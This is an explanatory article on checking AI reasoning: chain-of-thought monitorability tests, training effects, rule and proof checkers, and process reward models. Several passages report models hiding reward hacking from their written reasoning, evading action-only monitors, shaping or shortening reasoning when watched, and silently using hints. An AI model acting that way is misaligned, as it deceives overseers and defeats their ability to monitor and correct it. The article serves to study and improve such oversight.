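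Anthropic ran a test like this in 2025. Naru News recounts that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written intermediate results to finish a long calculation. A poor score on hints therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of all written reasoning is for show. If a model ignores every hint, the tester has no cases to score, so the test provides no evidence that the model's reasoning is faithful.

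A monitorability test checks whether a monitor can correctly predict something about a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, which doesn't have to be a full account of the computation. OpenAI's December 2025 suite is the most systematic attempt so far, with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some introduce a change, much like the hint above, and test whether the monitor can find the reason for the model's changed behaviour in its chain of thought. Others use problems with few routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. The remaining evaluations have the monitor predict something that the testers can measure independently, such as whether a coding model cheated on its tests.

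*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the suite, scores each monitor by multiplying its catch rate by one minus its false alarm rate. A monitor that catches 80% of cases and has a false alarm rate of 10% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its false alarm rate is 100%.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding good results, and found no material loss of monitorability. But monitorability was very low in the Scruples environment, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

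A deployer can make reasoning easier to monitor by choosing a smaller model that reasons at length over a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model can roughly match the larger one, but it uses more computation and is slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and the scoring code, so a deployer with access to a model's chain of thought can run the tests on that model.

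These tests don't measure whether steps are correct. The tests on solution routes come closest, but a monitor can identify the theorem a model used without detecting that the model misapplied it.

### What models can do without writing it down

The findings of December 2025 depended partly on a limitation of the models. The Frontier Model Forum explains that standard designs can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them out, so much of the work on a hard problem has to appear in the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this opportunity for oversight "new and fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with contributors from several rival laboratories.

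The limitation had weakened a good deal by the end of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

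*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate estimate, from a wider set of tasks, of the task length in human working time at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a range from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. The same forecasters' earlier median prediction was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

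OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives some reasons for the change. Models get better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lowering it is a main aim of initial training. Some changes in architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and mentions a press report that Astra is a "looped" model, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing each word.

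The November study also covers controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase it. AISI tested it by instructing models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Controllability also differs between companies' models. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of it than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

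OpenAI concludes from unwritten reasoning and controllability that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it calls both imperfect proxies for monitorability. More direct measurements support this conclusion. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra, which reports lower monitorability on the standard evaluations than for earlier models. Google has acknowledged a similar decline for Gemini 4 Argon. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In AISI's simulated sandbox tests, recent models also got past an action-only monitor more often than earlier models did. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour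 that is difficult to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

Tests of faithfulness are also becoming harder to interpret. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and a model that suspects it is being tested may treat a planted hint differently from a real note in a claim file. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so deployers should probably not mention the checker in the model's instructions.

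How far a deployer can trust a reasoning record depends largely on how long the task would take a person. A trained adjuster could settle the kitchen-floor claim in well under 40 minutes. Insurance isn't competition mathematics, but it would be unwise to assume that a current model needs its five written steps to reach 2,700 dollars. It may reach the figure first and write the steps afterwards. A review of several hundred claims that would take a person a week is still likely to require the model to write out its working, so that record deserves more trust as an account of how the model did the task.

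### When training reaches the written reasoning

The decline so far has come largely from models becoming more capable. Developers can also cause a decline by training a model on verdicts about its reasoning. In the insurance example, suppose the model takes its figure from the note about what the customer expects and mentions the note in its reasoning. A verifier rightly rejects that reasoning, and training penalizes the model for it. The model can avoid the penalty by working from the policy, or by still using the note but not mentioning it. If the verifier sees only the written steps, both changes get the same reward.

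Google reported something similar in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes. To estimate the effect of training on chains of thought, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The model in that run engaged in reward hacking, meaning it got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

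Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. Anyone tracking those terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

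OpenAI has reported a milder case, in which it unintentionally graded chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability, and it aims to avoid grading reasoning. The two cases are compatible if the harm depends on how strong the pressure is and what it targets.

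Keeping the grader away from the reasoning may not be enough to protect it. Pressure on the output alone can obscure the chain of thought, as the title of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* indicates. In one of the paper's tests, a model learns which objects activate a detector and has to work out whether a new object would. The researchers penalise the word "detector" only in the model's output, then check whether the model also uses the word less in its chain of thought.

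All this complicates process supervision, which trains a model directly on judgments of its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice", but accepts that process supervision may turn out to be the right approach even if it makes reasoning less monitorable. That seems reasonable, since the right choice probably depends on the use. For a tutoring program that shows students how to solve equations, correct steps matter more than an accurate account of how the model found them. If an agent can make payments, being unable to see its reasons could do more harm than an occasional clumsy step.

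Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose using training to make reasoning more informative. They add a training stage that rewards chains of thought with high mutual information with the model's own output. Mutual information measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a chain of thought C and an output Y, it is

I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought and H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the chain of thought has no bearing on the output, the two terms are equal and the value is zero. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

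The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression of its chain of thought, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In undamaged models, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. These results are promising, but the reward does not measure whether the reasoning is correct. A chain of thought that cites the storm clause and reliably leads to a payment under it is highly informative about the output but still wrong. Mutual information would also be high if the chain of thought just stated the answer in advance, so separate tests like the one on unsafe responses are still needed.

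A deployer that uses verdicts only to block or escalate answers doesn't add to this pressure, because it isn't training the model. It would add to it if it fine-tuned the model on records that its verifier had approved.

### When to require a self-contained justification

Suppose a checker confirms every step of the model's reasoning on the insurance claim against the report and the policy, and redoes the sums. The payment is then right for the reasons given, even if the model took the figure from a note in the file. But the checker can't conclude that the model will follow the same steps on the next claim. Even a hundred approved records wouldn't show that if the model could have written the same text while relying on something else. Tests that plant hints or change a step in the reasoning are better evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

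For decisions about a single answer, the deployer can avoid much of the problem by requiring a self-contained justification, one that a reader can check from the cited material without seeing the chain of thought or trusting the model. To claim that no exclusion applies, the model would have to list every exclusion in the policy, with the fact that rules it out and where that fact appears in the report. For the exclusion of homes left empty for more than 60 days, it would have to state how long the owners had been away. According to the report, they were away for three months, so any entry that allowed the payment would contradict the page it cited. The reader would still have to check the list against the policy for missing exclusions.

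A justification that cites evidence for its premises is worth requiring when the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, when a model could do the task without writing out its reasoning, or when the developer may have trained the reasoning to please a grader. It also suits work where the reasons are part of the product, since the customer or the court will read the justification but never see the chain of thought. The model has to write more and the checker has to read more, and the method works only to the extent that the premises can be checked against something outside the model. If an insurance adjuster's decision depends on whether a stain looks like a slow leak or a sudden burst, a citation to the photograph helps, but someone competent still has to look at it.

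A justification is a poor way to detect misconduct, because a model can defend a payment of 2,700 dollars without mentioning the medical file it opened. A deployer concerned about misconduct should keep the action log and, if it can get it, the raw chain of thought, and should not use either in later training. Reading the model's internal activations, which a later section covers, may eventually provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

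## Checking steps by rule, calculation or proof

A program can check some steps without using a language model to judge them. In the insurance example, it can redo the sum that ends in 2,700 dollars, look up clause 4 in the policy, and test whether three months is longer than 60 days. The same inputs always produce the same result, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the check. But a language model often supplies some of the inputs, and if those are wrong, the result can be wrong too.

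### What simple checks catch

In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) built a checker of this kind for questions about financial reports. It tests whether each cited passage exists and contains the numbers taken from it, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the units, scale, company and period agree. It has no access to the correct answer.

GPT-5.4 mini was tested on 1,000 questions that each needed at least two calculations. One system planned its searches, drafted answers and accepted the first draft that passed the checker. With a large computing budget, it got about 44% right, compared with about 40% for a single unchecked call. Planning and extra drafts may explain part of that difference. On a very small budget, the checked system got 1 question right and the single call got 180, because planning used up the budget before the model could answer.

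Even in the best case, more than half of the questions ended without a right answer. A number can appear in the cited table with the right unit and year but still come from the wrong row.

Simple rules can also reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studies programs that compare a model's mathematical answers with reference answers. It gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which such programs have difficulty matching. Converting the units before comparing the answers solves that case, but someone has to anticipate it and write the rule.

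### Steps with an answer key

Rules can check more of the reasoning when a task follows a fixed procedure. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) used such a task to train a model with "verifiable process reward models". These are programs, not trained models, and they compare each step with an answer key.

The task comes from systematic reviews, which pool the results of medical studies. Reviewers have to judge how likely each trial's design was to bias its results. To judge the randomisation, the model answers four questions, choosing from fixed answers, and a set of rules turns the answers into a rating:

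1. Did the trial report how it randomised patients? If not, the risk is moderate.
2. Was the method random? If not, the risk is high.
3. Could anyone predict the sequence? If so, the risk is moderate.
4. Is an imbalance between the groups at the start likely? If so, the risk is high. Otherwise, it is low.

The first rule that applies determines the rating. In one entry, a trial of stem cell transplants for Crohn's disease reported a computer-generated sequence that nobody could predict and groups that were similar at the start, so its risk is rated low.

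During training, the model earns a reward of

R = Σ (a·n + b·m) + o

where the sum runs over the steps. For each step, n scores whether the model asked the right question, m scores whether its answer matches the key, and a and b are fixed weights. The last term, o, scores the final rating. The table gives the accuracy of those ratings on one test set, CochraneForest, for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

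| What the training rewarded | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 32.9% |
| Steps that match the key, without the final rating | 40.2% |
| The final rating only | 81.5% |
| The final rating, and steps that a language model approved | 78.2% |
| The final rating, and steps that match the key | 87.9% |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding the final rating. Checking steps against the key added 6.4 points, while having a language model judge the steps lowered accuracy. On trials from reviews outside the Cochrane collection used for training, the step checks raised accuracy by less, from 56.8% to 60.7%.

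The comparison with the answer key is exact, but the key is mostly another language model's interpretation of the trials, so it is less independent than the word "verifiable" suggests. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the answers for the individual steps after being shown the correct final rating. Two master's students checked 20 of these records and judged 96.7% of the answers correct, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

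Pronesti and colleagues also report that 89.5% of the trained model's ratings followed from its own answers to the questions, and that 75.0% both followed and were correct. That would mean 14.5% followed but were wrong, which is more than the 12.1% error rate for all ratings, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Following the rules also doesn't show that the model used the right evidence. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of judgment, therefore counts rule violations separately from "blind guesses", which are correct ratings that the evidence doesn't support.

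When there is no fixed list of questions, a developer can train a model to write its reasoning in a form a program can read. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, using a method they call verifiable process supervision. They first trained models on 10,000 examples written in set phrases, such as "It captures the pawn on f4" and "Black's win rate is about 87.03%". A program then extracted each claim by its position in the text and checked it against the rules of chess or the analysis of Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. Numerical claims earned full credit if they fell within a set tolerance, and less as the error grew.

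The reward combined the scores for format, the chosen move and the claims. Training gave more weight to the kinds of claim that the model still got wrong. If μ is the model's recent average score on one kind of claim, its weight is proportional to exp((1 − μ)/T), where T controls how strongly the weighting favors weak areas. For one of the models tested, Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training | Best move found | Average error in claimed win rates | Chosen move is the one its own analysis rated highest |
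| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set phrases only | 21% | 31 points | 96% |
| Then rewards for good moves | 53% | 45 points | 72% |
| Then rewards for good moves and true claims | 54% | 22 points | 98% |

Rewarding only the moves made the model play much better but explain itself worse. After the same training, a second model's moves matched its own analysis only 31% of the time. A smaller experiment on school mathematics gave similar results. Rewarding correct calculations as well as correct answers raised the share of correct calculations from 66% to 91%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 76%.

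A deployer can't assume that a model with better answers also has better reasons. The checked model's reasons were still far from accurate, since an average error of 22 points could make a lost position look even.

### Rules written from a policy

Many workplace tasks come with a policy document instead of an answer key. Bhat and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, turn such documents into the checks that interwhen runs while another model is working. One retail policy requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment source. The resulting check compares the refund account in the agent's request with the payment source in the record so far. If they differ, it blocks the refund and gives the reason. If the record doesn't yet include the payment source, it returns "unknown" and lets the work continue.

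A program can't easily find the relevant values in free-form reasoning, so checking it requires an extra stage. At intervals, interwhen starts a second run of the model from the same point and asks it to list the values, without disturbing the main run. In these tests, extraction errors affected 0.04% of the states checked in a maze task and none of 14,600 tool calls, though both have far tidier formats than an adjuster's notes.

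On 114 simulated telecom tasks, Qwen3-30B scored 32% without checks and 42% with checks written from the policy alone. A task counted as solved only if the model reached the right result with the right actions. Rules derived from a few earlier runs raised the score to 71%. One of these rules corrected a mismatch between the policy, which allowed a customer up to 2 GB of extra data, and the benchmark, which required exactly 2 GB. Such rules may partly capture quirks of the benchmark, so 42% is a better guide to what a company gets at first, when it has only its policy document to work from.

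The last addition, a test for missing actions, raised the score to 88%. A small language model listed the actions that each request called for, and a program checked whether the agent had taken them, so the test was only as reliable as the model's list. When the agent had to interact with a simulated customer instead of getting all the information at the start, the full system raised the score from 25% to 55%.

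The benefit also depends on the model. On VitaBench, a harder benchmark, checks raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 17% to 23% but GPT-5.4 only from 55.0% to 57.7%. Vague policies caused another problem. Checks based on a rule against using tools before having the necessary information sometimes blocked safe actions.

Bhat and colleagues work out when interruptions of this kind help. In their simplified model, a compliant run breaks the policy at the next step with probability δ, and a run that has broken it recovers with probability γ. In the long run it is compliant for a share γ/(γ + δ) of the time. If d and f are the catch rate and false alarm rate per step, the checks change the two probabilities to

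γ′ = d·p + (1 − d)·γ

δ′ = (1 − f)·δ + f·q

where p is the chance that feedback repairs a real violation and q is the chance that feedback on a false alarm causes one.

Suppose a compliant agent has a 2% chance of committing a violation at each step (δ), and an agent in violation has a 1% chance of correcting itself (γ). The run is then compliant 33% of the time. Compliance rises to 94% with a check that detects 70% of violations (d) and raises false alarms on 5% of compliant steps (f), if its feedback repairs half of the violations it detects (p) and 10% of false alarms cause a violation (q). A poor check that detects 10% of violations and raises false alarms on 40% of compliant steps would lower compliance to 26%, if its feedback still repairs half of the violations it detects and 40% of false alarms cause a violation. In this model, a check that never raises false alarms can't make compliance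 worse as long as its feedback repairs violations at least as often as the agent would by itself.

Amazon Web Services sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks, which checks answers against formal versions of a customer's policies. A language model translates an answer into logic, and a solver tests it against the rules. When the product became generally available in August 2025, Amazon advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy. That is the vendor's own best case, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. The interwhen results come from a different system, so they can't confirm or refute Amazon's figure, but they are a good reason to test such a product on real requests, including ones the policy's writers didn't foresee.

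### What a proof checker confirms

The strictest checks use formal proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or models write both a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. The kernel rejects a proof that skips a case the statement covers.

Lean could confirm that 4,000 dollars minus 20% and then minus 500 dollars leaves 2,700 dollars. It would confirm this even if the customer's excess were really 1,000 dollars, because the statement doesn't include the policy's terms. Formal statements can also mean something other than what they appear to mean. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a theorem about amounts owed could be correctly proved and still describe a debt wrongly.

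The problem is worse when a model also writes the formal statements. Yin describes Safe, a system that checks steps of a model's reasoning in Lean. Lean's kernel checks proofs reliably, but a language model writes each step's formal statement and determines which cases it covers. When Safe can't translate a step, it reports a "failed formalization", which is more useful than a guess because a reviewer can see which step still needs attention.

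Bhat and colleagues had a model write a policy's rules in Lean, write a program to test each rule, and prove that the program matched the rule. A person then only has to compare the Lean rules with the original policy. Agents using these checks scored 84% on the telecom tasks, compared with 88% when they used Python checks that people had validated by hand. The proofs can't supply a rule that the policy left out.

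*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes a system that makes these dependencies explicit. The system issues a certificate with an answer or action only if Lean accepts the proof and an audit finds no undeclared assumptions. The audit matters because Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets a user leave a proof unfinished. A model or a person must still judge some declared assumptions, such as whether a passage contradicts a claim.

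Koomullil, who works for the company Ascendr, ran the tests of the system. In one test, certificates for an agent that handles files blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands, but short of the 95% target. The conditions set for the agent's actions were too narrow to cover the remaining attacks, so an action proven to meet them could still be unsafe.

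Formal proof is most valuable when the statement is short and settled but the argument is too long for anyone to read. The clearest example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 found with the company's model Claude.

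*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that the communities certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks. Reading the proof at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), reports computer checks that confirmed the proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

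The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from a known family of "trivial" ones, has real part 1/2. It takes only a few lines to state, and mathematicians can compare those lines and the definitions behind them with a statement they have agreed on for more than a century. The kernel can then check the proof. An insurer, however, needs new formal statements for every claim, describing what happened to a particular floor, and someone has to check them against the damage report.

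### When a step is missing

Confirming every written step doesn't show that the reasoning is complete. Suppose a model lists the items that meet some condition. The list is correct if every item on it belongs there, and complete if no item that belongs is missing. A checker can test correctness by going through the list one item at a time. To test completeness, it needs the full set of items that belong or a proof that there are no others.

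In the insurance example, if the model never mentions exclusions, a program could confirm the cause, the clause and both calculations and still pass a payment that the 60-day exclusion rules out. More checks of the same four steps won't reveal the omission.

One remedy is to build the list of exclusions from the policy before the model starts. A program can then reject any record that lacks a finding for a listed exclusion. This doesn't help if the list omits an amendment to the policy. It also doesn't show that any finding is true, so a second check still has to compare each finding with the damage report.

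Some omissions can't be checked against a list. A program can't establish that a patient has no other disease that would explain the symptoms, or that a lawyer has considered every argument the other side might raise. Yin argues that completeness is possible only for properties that someone can specify formally, and that checks on open-ended factual questions can at best confirm what the model has proposed. This seems right about guarantees, but a doctor's checklist can still catch many omissions without proving that none remain.

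### Grading verifiers by their standard of truth

Yin proposes a taxonomy called Verification Autonomy Levels, which grades verifiers by where their standard of truth comes from and what a pass guarantees. It is not an industry standard. The insurance examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees | Insurance example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | A language model's own judgment | Nothing | A model says that no exclusion applies |
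| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem's text or code | The item matches those rules | The record cites a clause that exists |
| L2 | Independent facts, such as known answers or measurements | The items tested are correct | The payment equals an adjuster's own figure |
| L3 | A property in a formal system that can always settle it | Nothing is missing for that one property | Every exclusion on a fixed list has a finding |
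| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Completeness within that domain | None for a whole claim |
| L5 | A system that could settle any property | Complete answers to everything, which is impossible | None |

Adding a second language model doesn't raise a check above L0, because the two models may make similar errors. Adding more test data doesn't turn an L2 check into an L3 check, because no number of correct samples can prove that nothing is missing.

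Under this scheme, the final ratings that Pronesti and colleagues used count as L2 because they come from human reviewers. The answers for individual steps come from Llama and appear to be L0 by Yin's own rule, even though a program compares them exactly. In Safe, the kernel is L4, but the statements it receives are L0. Grading each part separately is more informative than giving the whole system a single grade, because it shows which part a person should inspect.

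The levels are a poor guide to how well a verifier works in practice, so deployers also need measured error rates. The interwhen test for missing actions relies on a language model's list, which makes its standard L0, yet adding it raised the telecom score by about 17 points. The rules written from the policy added only 10. A high-level standard doesn't prevent false alarms. The financial checker FinVerify could consult filed figures and still rejected 39% of correct answers in one test.

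The evidence for the scheme is also modest. Yin reviewed 17 papers but classified 11 of them from their abstracts alone. Adding verification didn't improve accuracy in two of the four case studies, the ones on mathematics and code generation.

One verifier passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the model it was supposed to check had given it the wrong subproblems. An insurer could make the same mistake by letting the model that settles a claim choose which exclusions the checking program looks up.

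## Checking steps with trained reward models and language-model critics

Many reasoning steps can't be checked against a rule or answer key. For example, whether an insurance policy's clause on escaping water covers a slow leak behind a wall is a matter of interpretation. The automatic options for such steps are a model trained to score them or a language model prompted to criticise them. Both can judge anything written in words, but on Yin's scale a pass from either does not guarantee that a step is correct, so their usefulness depends on how they were built and how often they err.

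### How a process reward model scores a solution

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how Alibaba's Qwen team built theirs. They replaced the part of the model that predicts the next word with a small part that outputs a number, then trained the model on solutions with labelled steps. The model reads the problem and the steps in order, and at the end of each step it outputs a probability p that the step is correct. The usual loss for a step, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

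−[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the label marks the step as correct and 0 if not. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Developers often train only on the steps up to and including the first error. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, give the reason that it may be unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake. Under this convention, the scores imply a probability for each possible position of the first error:

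P(first error at step j) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pⱼ₋₁ · (1 − pⱼ)

If a three-step solution gets scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, there is a 10% chance that the first error is at step 1, a 63% chance that it is at step 2, a 5% chance that it is at step 3, and a 22% chance that there is no error. Reducing the summed loss is the same as raising the probability of the labeled position.

A system has to combine the step scores to accept or reject a whole solution. It can use, for example, the minimum, the product or the last score. If the step scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.60 and 0.95, the minimum is 0.60, the product is about 0.55, and the last score is 0.95. With a pass mark of 0.75, the solution fails under the first two rules and passes under the third.

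Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which is the probability that every step is correct if each score is an accurate probability given the steps before it. But the product falls as solutions get longer. Twenty steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.54, slightly lower than that of the four-step solution with one doubtful step. The minimum doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful. The right choice also depends on what the labels measured.

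### Where the step labels come from

Human annotators are the most direct source of step labels. For Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset, people labelled the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current reward model, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Human labels are noisy, though. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of theirs because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous.

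Sampling completions is a cheaper way to label steps than having people read them. In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cut a solution off after a step, had a model finish it several times, and scored the step by the fraction of completions that reached the reference answer. A step scores 0.75 if 6 of 8 completions do. Math-Shepherd, which another team developed independently, labels a step correct if at least one completion succeeds and incorrect otherwise. OmegaPRM, a Google method from 2024, reduces computation by using binary search to find the first step from which completions stop succeeding. All three methods need a reference answer for every problem.

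A wrong step can score well because the model that completes the solution may ignore the mistake, correct it or make a second mistake that cancels it. A correct step gets a low score when that model can't finish the problem. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most of the noise in the labels to the limits of the completing model. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on such labels gave a high score to the claim "481 is prime", although 481 is 13 × 37, and a low score to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

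Suppose that, on a hard problem, the completing model succeeds 20% of the time from a sound step and 10% from a wrong one. With eight completions per step, Math-Shepherd's rule would label 17% of sound steps "wrong" and 57% of wrong steps "correct". A stronger completing model would fail less often after sound steps, but it would probably also recover from more of the wrong ones.

Language models can also label steps directly. Zhang and colleagues compared all three sources of labels by training reward models on each. They used PRM800K for the human labels. For the other two sources, they labelled one set of solutions both by sampling completions and with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

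| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Accuracy when picking the best of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

F1 here combines the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error with the share of error-free solutions it accepts. Training on human labels gave the highest F1 by a wide margin, with under a third of the data. The order reverses for picking the best of eight solutions, but the differences are small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three.

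Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference in what the tests count. The best-of-eight test counts only final answers, so a verifier gets no credit for rejecting a right answer reached through bad reasoning. On such solutions, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K. Some published reward models had effectively become outcome reward models. They gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. How often a verifier picks right answers is therefore a poor basis for choosing one to catch the storm-clause mistake.

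The Qwen team addressed this by keeping only solutions for which the completions and the language model placed the error in the same spot. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels. The team's final 7-billion-parameter model, built with this filter, found 53.9% of the errors in solutions that reached right answers, far more than earlier open models did.

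The source of the labels also affects how to combine the scores. A model trained on completions estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so its last score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for such models, while the product or the minimum suited models trained on human or language-model labels. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with the maximum. In one test on school mathematics, their models trained on the exact shares reached 80.3% with the maximum and 77.8% with the minimum. With yes-or-no labels, the minimum was slightly better, at 79.2% against 78.1%.

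Researchers disagree about whether to keep the shares or convert them to yes-or-no labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses the share as the target y in the loss, so that uncertain steps have less influence on training. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches on unfiltered data, but yes-or-no labels were clearly better after filtering. They argue that a step is either correct or not, and that giving a correct step a target of 0.75 makes the model worse at separating correct steps from incorrect ones.

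### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

The case for labelling steps historically rests on two studies that seem to disagree. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, some only on whether the final answer was right and others to imitate solutions people had written out. The model wrote 96 solutions for each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model determined which to use.

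| What the model learned from | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

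Outcome supervision did nearly as well as process supervision on final answers, and it needed only a few tokens of labelling per problem instead of hundreds. But the models trained on final answers produced far more correct answers with faulty reasoning.

An outcome reward model removed much of that difference too. When the researchers used one to train the model further, instead of rewarding right answers directly, the share of right answers with faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The lowest share, 3.4%, came from combining human solutions with an outcome reward model. A process reward model used the same way gave 3.8%, but annotators checked only 200 right answers per model, too few to distinguish the two results.

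The likely explanation is that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but a system rewarded for user satisfaction could earn high rewards by manipulating its users.

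When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions whose solutions scored lowest, its error rate on the questions it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI started from the base version of GPT-4 and used harder competition problems. Their process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. It clearly beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

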